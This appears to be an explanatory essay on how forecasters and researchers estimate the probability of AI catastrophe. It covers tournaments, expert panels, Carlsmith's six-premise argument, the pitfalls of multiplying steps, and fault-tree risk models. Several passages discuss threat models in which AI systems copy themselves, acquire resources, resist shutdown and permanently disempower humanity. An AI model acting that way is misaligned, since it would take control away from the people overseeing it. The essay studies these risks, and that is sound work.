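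They explain the reasoning with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could settle on any of these numbers, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

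This argument assumes that serious work leads everyone to the same answer, which is doubtful for AI risk. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster who thinks the others are biased has a reason to copy their bias, and that one who has found an obscure but important article has a reason to ignore it. Large teams reduce the second problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

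Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in a randomised experiment, using questions whose answers they could check. People under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as people under an ordinary scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than people with neither incentive. The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but it cannot show that forecasters who try hard are accurate about 2100.

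In the tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the experts and superforecasters. Only the predictions about other people counted towards the reciprocal score, so a participant could do well with any opinion about AI. In practice, the people with the best scores gave lower estimates of the risk:

| Group | Participants | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
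|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters in the top fifth | 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 30 (29 for extinction) | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts in the top fifth | 5 | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting events, the lower estimates deserve more weight. Hadshar cites evidence of such a link for short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether it extends to long-range ones. The superforecasters were also better than the experts only at predicting the opinions of other superforecasters. They had an advantage there unrelated to AI, because they belonged to a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts with one another.

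Another possible explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Most of the AI risk forecasters were superforecasters with low estimates, so people who made this assumption would have scored better if their own estimates were low. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people strongly concerned about AI risk did overestimate how much long-run risk others saw.

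### Why so few people changed their minds

Neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion, even though participants could earn money by being persuasive. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for support for their existing views and worried less about being wrong when the answer lay decades away. As evidence, they note that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The same pattern would appear if these people sincerely believed the danger would come later, as the superforecasters also did. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 short-run questions settled by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

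Several participants blamed the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast about pandemics. This participant had about a dozen teammates, most with anonymous usernames, and often waited more than a week for comments, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another had wanted to arrange calls, because written comments posted days apart seemed a poor way to discuss such complicated subjects.

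The disagreement may also have been about more than AI. Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. They may have thought the world was more fragile than others did, and arguments about AI alone would not have changed that view.

### Percentages and odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked for percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, it first gave them examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

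The estimated chance of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. In a world of 8 billion people, that is a fall from 160 million expected deaths to about 270.

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency of uncertain estimates to move towards a number people have just seen. In a well-known experiment, people guessed that more African countries belonged to the United Nations if a roulette wheel had just stopped at a high number. The lightning example may have pulled the graduates' answers down, though answering in percentages may pull estimates up, because people rarely use percentages for chances below 1% in everyday life.

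Trying not to sound overconfident can make people overestimate small risks, as can asking them for percentages. In an example by titotal, a man who knows little about volcanoes gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years, because he thinks anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

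The graduates' lower answers are not necessarily closer to the truth. Their figure of 1 in 15 million was meant to cover extinction from every cause, but the superforecasters' median for natural causes alone, such as asteroids and volcanoes, was 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000.

The follow-up changed the format and added the examples together, so it cannot show which mattered more. One reader proposed helping to separate the effects by giving some people rare events expressed as percentages and others common events expressed as odds. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible than the public, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a small fraction of the effect would matter. If the AI experts' estimates moved by a factor of 100, their 3% would become 0.03%. Karger told 80,000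 Hours that researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

### Sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together a smaller group to discuss only AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 participants who were sceptical of AI risk were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 who were concerned about it were all experts, recommended by people in the effective altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

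Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. For this project, the term meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is much narrower than Ord's. It excludes a future in which AI takes permanent control but leaves billions of people alive in a rich economy.

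Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI.

Lack of effort probably does not explain the remaining gap. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

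The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. Such a finding would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%, and without one the concerned group would worry less. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that, on average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

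The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both put the chance of AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives much worse within the next thousand years. Karger concludes that they disagree mainly about timing. The thousand-year forecasts are less clear evidence for this than they look, because the question also covered a wider range of disasters, and some of the agreement may come from sceptics who expect severe harm but not extinction. The forecasts of when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future are better evidence, with a median of 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 in the concerned group.

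Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and expected humanity to fare badly once AI was much more capable. Some sceptics still considered their own estimates worryingly high. One argued that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance.

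### Questions that would change opinions

The institute measures how useful a question is by its "value of information", the amount by which a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate. A question about an event that would change the estimate greatly but will almost certainly not happen has little value. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an expert who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25% and considers an event that is 20% likely. If the event happens, the estimate will fall to 6.2%, and otherwise it will rise to 29.7%. The weighted average is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), because a forecaster who expected to become more worried on balance should already be more worried. The question's value depends on how far apart the two possible estimates are. A question like this is worth 5–10% as much as the most informative one possible, which is whether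 AI will cause the catastrophe.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such questions. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events with at least a 10% chance would most change their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100. Some events depended on earlier ones, like the branches of a tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight forecasters, seven of them officially designated superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their views.

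The most valuable question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. Its average value was 6.3% of the maximum. A question about whether AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, for example by preventing 5% of a country's voters from taking part in a national election, had a value of 3.6%. The researchers also took ten popular questions from forecasting websites. The most valuable of these, about success in aligning superhuman AI, had a value of 0.28%. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites.

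The superforecasters learned most from questions about actual harm, while the experts also valued questions about whether researchers had managed to align AI. The same news could therefore change one group's mind but not the other's. McCaslin and colleagues warn that the sample was small and that the forecasters made some of their estimates very quickly. The method also measures how people expect to react, and researchers can't check whether people do change their minds until the answers to the first questions are known.

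### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the institute began surveying a standing panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts include prominent computer scientists and economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median shows.

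When survey results shift, a standing panel makes it easier to tell whether people changed their minds or different people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 means a technology like electricity and 9 means one like agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

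The ninth wave of questions, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt with major risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the threshold for a catastrophe is the same as in the 2022 tournament. Panelists estimated its probability under different assumptions about progress by 2030. With slow progress, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. These are the experts' medians:

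| Progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

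The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 12% for the same kind of catastrophe by 2100, without assuming rapid progress. The panel's experts come from a wider range of fields, so their lower figures are not evidence that anyone has become less worried.

The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The death threshold for a catastrophe is about 16 million times higher. Panelists most often expected the smaller kind of event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

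Some of the questions concerned harms other than deaths. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. In the same scenario, the median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 is $70 billion, compared with $46 billion if progress is slow.

### From conditional to unconditional forecasts

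A conditional forecast has to be combined with the probability of its condition. In the panel's eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the year of agreement was 2050. The chance of such agreement by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), although a reader who saw only the year might take it for 50%.

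For the risk of catastrophe, each scenario has to count in proportion to its probability. If *r* is the chance of rapid progress and slow progress is the only alternative, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is

P(catastrophe) = r × 10% + (1 − r) × 2%

If the chance of rapid progress is 25%, the total risk of catastrophe is 2.5% + 1.5%, or 4%. If the chance is 50%, the total is 6%. The panel's scenarios also include moderate progress. If that had a 50% probability and a 5% risk of catastrophe, and the other two scenarios had a 25% probability each, the total would be 5.5%.

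These results are only approximate, because the 10% and the 2% are medians and may come from different people. Suppose that three experts hold these views:

| Expert | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Chance of rapid progress, case 1 | Overall risk, case 1 | Chance of rapid progress, case 2 | Overall risk, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 5% | 2.4% | 60% | 6.8% |
| B | 1% | 0.1% | 25% | 0.3% | 25% | 0.3% |
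| C | 40% | 10% | 80% | 34% | 10% | 13% |

In both cases, the medians are 10% for the risk with rapid progress, 2% for the risk with slow progress and 25% for the chance of rapid progress, so the formula gives an overall risk of 4%. But the median of the experts' individual overall risks is 2.4% in the first case and 6.8% in the second. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating each expert's overall risk before taking the median, or by asking experts for it directly.

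Rapid progress also may not cause the difference between the 10% and the 2%. In their 2021 paper, Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with face masks. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still expect more COVID-19 deaths if the government makes masks compulsory, because governments tend to act when an outbreak is bad. Similarly, experts who imagine rapid AI progress may also imagine a race between countries or weak regulation, and slowing the progress would not necessarily remove those dangers.

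### The panel's 23% figure

The 25% chance of rapid progress in these calculations is an assumption. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) points out that the institute asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of progress. The institute did not ask for the probability of rapid progress, although the panel's first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of it by 2030.

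An expert's own probability of rapid progress can be very different from the share of the panel she predicts will choose "rapid". Suppose she gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it by mistake if it does not. Her best prediction for the share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 10%, or 18%, almost twice her own probability. Another expert might rule out rapid progress and still answer 18%, because she expects 18% of the panel to choose it by mistake.

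The institute corrected the report in November 2025 after readers objected. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Readers cannot tell from the correction how the experts understood the question, which came with more than three pages of description. At least one panelist later admitted misreading it.

The institute chose this wording because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes and score the predictions. Critics suggested asking for both numbers, so that researchers would learn what the experts believe and still have predictions to score.

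## Arguments broken into steps and multiplied

The panel's forecasts of catastrophe depended on one condition, the speed of AI progress. Other analysts divide the whole path to a disaster into steps. They estimate the chance of each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and then multiply. For three steps the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the bar means "given". The rule is exact. An estimate that uses it can still be far wrong if the numbers are poor, or if the chosen steps are not the only way to the disaster.

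### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers one type of existential catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems that then permanently take power from humanity. He calls these systems APS, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and accurately represent what power over people would allow them to do.

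The danger comes from instrumental convergence, the idea Field asked researchers about. A system with a badly chosen objective could have reason to acquire money, computers and influence, and to resist anyone who interfered. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

| Premise (by 2070) | Chance, given the earlier premises | Running product |
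|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until practically all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
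| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises lower the result most. On the third, Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, because developers select systems by their behaviour and do not directly control their objectives. But a developer needs only a system that behaves well in the situations it will meet. Testing should expose many bad systems, and the threat of lawsuits or a public backlash should discourage companies from releasing doubtful ones. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of the end of human control. Damage on that scale might provoke recalls, new laws or a worldwide ban. It might not if competitors keep deploying risky systems because the safe ones cost more or do less.

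Carlsmith describes his numbers as unstable. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises. At least part of the increase must come from greater worry about a later premise or about routes outside the argument, because even if the first premise, which concerns timing, were certain, the other five would multiply to only 7.9%.

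### What the reviewers made of it

Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, published reviews of his argument by twelve people, including philosophers, AI safety researchers and forecasters. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters about the same premises. The table shows estimates from four of the reviewers and the superforecasters' median estimates from May 2023.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated overall risk |
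|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

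Half of the twelve reviewers put the overall risk at 2% or less. The highest estimate, more than 77%, came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was nearly four million times Thorstad's.

The separate steps show where people disagree. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. They expected powerful systems that are hard to control, but also expected people to contain the damage. Part of the gap comes from how people judge an outcome rather than how likely they think it is. Anyone who gives the sixth premise 40% thinks that permanent rule by AI would probably not be an existential catastrophe, and Carlsmith regards that as largely a question of ethics.

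Their medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for all six together. The two figures can differ because the medians may come from different people, as with the panel's conditional forecasts.

### Steps with a shared cause

Suppose that each of six steps has a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all six is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Now suppose that one hidden factor affects them all, so that every step is 90% likely if the factor is present and 10% likely if it is absent, and that the factor itself has a 50% chance. Each step, taken alone, still has a 50% chance. But the chance of all six is

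0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27

or 27%, which is 17 times higher. Multiplication gives the same answer if the analyst uses the right conditional probabilities. The first step has a 50% chance. Once it has happened, the hidden factor is probably present, so the second step has an 82% chance, the third 89%, and the rest about 90% each. The mistake is to write 50% every time.

In August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver used this method to give Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. As titotal recounts, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. New America's *Democracy's Revenge* (2016) notes that a month later Silver's estimate was still only about 5%. Trump won the nomination, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver's admission that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

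The reasoning behind the 2% forecast was weak, although one upset does not refute the forecast, since events with a 2% chance should happen one time in 50. titotal thinks the most likely error was to ignore the connection between the stages. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* (2016) describes one such connection. By January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to favour him, so surviving the early stages had made the later ones easier. Silver was right that a long series of hurdles hurts outsiders, and a forecaster who ignored the hurdles would have overrated earlier candidates who briefly led the polls and then collapsed.

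The steps towards an AI catastrophe probably have shared causes too. If governments and companies respond badly to warnings, for example, they are more likely to deploy dangerous systems and less likely to contain them. Someone estimating Carlsmith's fifth premise has to imagine a world where companies have released systems that seek power, earlier and smaller failures have not stopped them, and the damage has passed $1 trillion, but can easily picture today's world instead. Carlsmith acknowledges this danger in his method and says he considerably raised the probability he gave the fourth premise to allow for the second and third, but nobody can check whether he raised it enough.

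### The number of steps and the missing routes

The result also depends on how many steps the analyst uses. Many people hesitate to call anything more than 90% likely. Someone who never goes above 90% for any step can get at most 53% from six steps and 28% from twelve, however strong the evidence. Soares used three steps, at 85%, 95% and 95%. Carlsmith tried a three-step version of his own argument and again got about 5%, but he had set out to make the two versions agree and was used to thinking in six steps, so this was a weak test of whether the number of steps matters.

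Multiplying the steps also gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe. A laboratory might build an APS system out of curiosity rather than strong incentive, or accidentally release one that nobody found attractive to deploy. A system that fell short of the APS definition might still seek power. Carlsmith therefore treats his 5% as a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI before 2070, and would add a percentage point or two for these other cases. He leaves out people who use AI to seize power, and AI that does fatal harm without seeking power. Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65%, well above his product of 44%, suggests that he thought multiplication left out a good deal of the risk.

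Soares objected that the argument runs in the wrong direction. He thinks survival requires many things to go right, so the analyst should multiply the chances of those things instead. If each probability is a single number, the direction makes no difference as long as the analyst is consistent. In practice, people who list the conditions for disaster tend to get a low risk, while people who list the conditions for survival tend to get a high one. A list of conditions for survival can also leave out ways to survive. Humanity survived the Cold War without meeting any tidy set of requirements, and many specialists think it could survive AI in the same way.

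Carlsmith defends the method by arguing that a direct guess at the conclusion has the same problem in a less visible form. Some outcomes do require several things to happen, and a person who guesses directly may forget that, but faults in either method do not show that the other is better.

For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, the health economist Bates asked 42 readers of online forums for the chance that an out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. They also gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's.

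| | Direct estimate | Product of the six averages |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 respondents | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| The 14 who called themselves experts | 39.1% | 29.6% |

Multiplying the steps gave an estimate about a fifth lower than the direct one for the whole group, and about a quarter lower for the experts. This could be because long chains of steps bias people downwards, because the direct estimates included routes that the steps left out, or because gut feeling overstates the risk. Among these respondents, the estimate depended much more on who was asked than on which method was used.

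### Ranges in place of single numbers

An analyst who is unsure of a step's probability can enter a range. A Monte Carlo simulation, which engineers also use to handle uncertainty, draws a random value for each step from its range and multiplies the values. Repeating this thousands of times produces a distribution of estimates for the overall risk.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a simulation of this type built on Carlsmith's premises. The modellers started with his six probabilities and gave each one a wider and wider spread around the same median. As the spread grew, the median overall risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed. In a second version, they matched the spread at each step to the disagreement among the reviewers. Half of the simulated risks were then below 1%, but a tenth were above 15%.

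The reason for the fall is easier to see with the six steps from before. Let each be either 10% or 90% likely, with equal chances, but this time independently of the others. A typical draw contains three low values and three high ones, and its product is 0.1³ × 0.9³, or 0.07%. One draw in 64 consists entirely of high values and yields 53%. The mean over all draws is 1.6%, exactly as if each step had been fixed at 50%. A single low value ruins a product, and a high value elsewhere cannot repair it, so most results are tiny and a few are very large. The mean stays where it was because, for any two uncertain quantities *x* and *y*,

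E[xy] = E[x] E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the mean and the covariance, cov, is zero if the two are independent. In the simulation of Carlsmith's model the mean did slip slightly, but only because the modellers had held the median of each input constant instead of its mean.

Bates found the same pattern in the forum survey. Bates simulated 5,000 respondents by drawing an answer to each question at random from the real ones, so one simulated respondent might combine the answers of six people. Slightly more than half of these combinations gave an overall risk below 3%, but the mean was nearly 10% because about one in 20 gave a risk of 50% or more.

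The essay's headline figure is lower still, at 1.6%. It is the geometric mean of the odds, which is calculated by converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root for n estimates, and converting the result back to a probability. For two estimates of 1% and 50%, this method gives about 9%, while the ordinary mean is 25.5%. A few very low answers can lower the result a lot. Dropping the lowest and highest tenth of the answers to each question, as a reader suggested, raised the headline figure from 1.6% to about 7%.

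The random mixing also assumes that answers to different questions are independent. If an optimist gives 10% at each of six steps and a pessimist gives 90%, their overall risks average 27%, but shuffling their answers lowers the mean to 1.6%, as in the two six-step examples. The effect was smaller but still large in Bates's data, where the mean was about 17% when each respondent's six answers stayed together and nearly 10% after shuffling.

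### Mean or median

Bates argues that the mean misleads people who have to make plans. If AI probably poses little danger but might pose a great deal, preparing for a medium danger suits neither case. Bates says funders should spend more on finding out which case is true, and concludes that people concerned with AI have been overestimating the risk.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* rejects that second conclusion because it implies that being less sure of one's beliefs makes the world safer. The paper shows that the effect reverses if the argument is about survival instead of catastrophe. If survival requires six things to go right and each is uncertain, wider ranges lower the median chance of survival, so more ignorance makes the world look more dangerous. The paper treats both effects as illusions, because anyone who asks for the probability of catastrophe is asking for the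 mean rather than the median.

They are right about this. Imagine ten planes that look the same. Nine have a 0.1% chance of crashing on their next flight and the tenth has a 50% chance. The median risk is 0.1%, but a passenger who boards one at random has a (9 × 0.1% + 50%)/10, or 5.09%, chance of crashing. She should use this mean, rather than the median, to decide whether to board. Bates's advice to funders still holds, since the value of an inspection depends on the spread of the risks, and here she should pay a good price for one that picks out the faulty plane.

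The method that Bates used comes from a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with hundreds of billions of stars. For that problem, the spread does change the answer. If there were a 50% chance of 10 billion civilisations and a 50% chance of none, the average would be 5 billion, but seeing no sign of them would not be surprising. The answer depends on the probability that the number is below one, which is determined by the low end of the distribution and not by its mean.

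Some forecasters prefer to combine different people's estimates using the geometric mean of odds, because it has been more accurate than simple averages on large sets of questions with known answers. That is a reason to use it for combining experts' estimates, but not for summarising one person's uncertainty about her own estimate.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Widening the ranges does nothing about an error in the argument itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk on the assumption that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

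P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose that a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 5% if it did. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

or about 1 in 2,000. That is 500 times the reported figure, and practically all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. In the example that Ord and colleagues use, the report's figure is one in a billion, and they put both the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw at one in a thousand. The answer is then just over one in a million.

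A 1% chance of a serious flaw is a plausible assumption. Ord and colleagues cite research on a large database of biomedical papers, which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Studies of hospital drug charts imply dose errors in about 1–2% of cases, even though patients' lives depend on the calculations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained mistakes, mostly in rounding or copying.

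To estimate the chance of a flaw, they suggest looking separately at the background theory, the model built from it and the calculations:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

The calculation for an asteroid, for example, could fail because the theory of gravity is inadequate, because the model leaves out the pull of another planet, or because somebody confused two units of measurement. For AI, an inadequate theory or model is a much bigger concern than a calculation mistake, because there is no established theory of how advanced systems will behave and the arithmetic involves only six numbers.

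Their test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody could justify that much confidence in the argument behind the number, so almost all the risk a careful reader assigns to the collider will come from the second half of the formula.

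One objection is that a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. That is correct for ordinary probabilities, but a calculated figure close to zero has almost no room to fall. Another objection is that some chance of error always remains, so no argument could ever reassure anyone. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each has a 1% chance of failing, both fail only one time in 10,000, and the risk in the example above drops from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 170,000.

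A more serious difficulty is that the reader has to guess how large the risk would be if the argument were flawed. A physicist's proof that a new toaster cannot destroy the world may well contain a mistake, but the toaster would still be harmless. The 5% in the example makes sense only if there was some reason to worry before the calculation.

For AI, the correction changes very low estimates the most. Thorstad's figure of 0.00002% is one in five million. If there is a 1% chance that the six premises describe the danger wrongly, and a 1% risk of catastrophe in that case, the total becomes about 1 in 10,000, or 500 times his figure. Carlsmith's 5% changes much less. With a 20% chance that his argument is unsound, the total would be 4.4% if the risk in that case were 2%, and 6% if it were 10%.

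## Engineering models of the path from AI capability to mass harm

Carlsmith's premises are too broad for anyone to measure. Engineers who study rare disasters divide the path to harm into smaller steps, until they can estimate the probability of each one from tests, accident records or specialists' judgment. Several research groups are now trying to do the same for AI. They have worked mainly on misuse, because it resembles crimes and attacks that already happen.

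### Fault trees and event trees

Much of the method behind these models goes back to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls the study the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

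An analyst who draws a fault tree starts with the disaster, such as damage to a reactor's core, and works backward to its causes. She joins the causes with AND if they must all happen, and with OR if any one is enough. For independent causes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the rules are

P(all of them) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A simple reactor, for example, might lose its cooling if both of its pumps fail or if its power supply fails. Each pump has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and the power supply has a 0.1% chance. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01%, so the total risk is about 0.11%. The fault tree also shows the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that cause the disaster, which here are the pair of pumps and the power supply alone. The power supply accounts for about nine-tenths of the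 risk, so a third pump would hardly help.

An event tree runs forward from a first event. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a company releases, without adequate safeguards, an AI model that can write very convincing fraudulent messages. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences then miss the new attacks, and whether an attack then reaches critical infrastructure. With invented chances of 50%, 20% and 5%, the worst branch, in which all three happen, has a probability of 0.5%. The other branches end in minor disruption or nothing. Analysts often combine event trees with fault trees, using the event tree for the sequence and the fault tree to work out why a particular defence might fail.

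The classical method assumes that the analyst can list the possible failures in advance. A reactor has known parts, and engineers can test a pump thousands of times. A general-purpose AI system has no comparable list of parts, works in open-ended settings, and can make mistakes that look like correct answers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* therefore calls the method a poor fit for AI without significant adaptation.

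Unlike pumps, attackers also learn. Touzet and colleagues point out that someone's first 100 failed attempts affect how they make the 101st. An analyst who treats attempts as independent, with the same odds each time, will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

### Bands instead of exact probabilities

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from the features of an AI system instead of a list of known accidents. They sort these features into capabilities, subject knowledge, "affordances" (what the system has access to and can act on) and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors ask how each feature could lead to harm, either because the system is good at something or because it is bad at it. They trace paths forward from the features to the harm, then backward from the harm to the features that would make it possible.

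For the likelihood of a scenario, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a product of three terms:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

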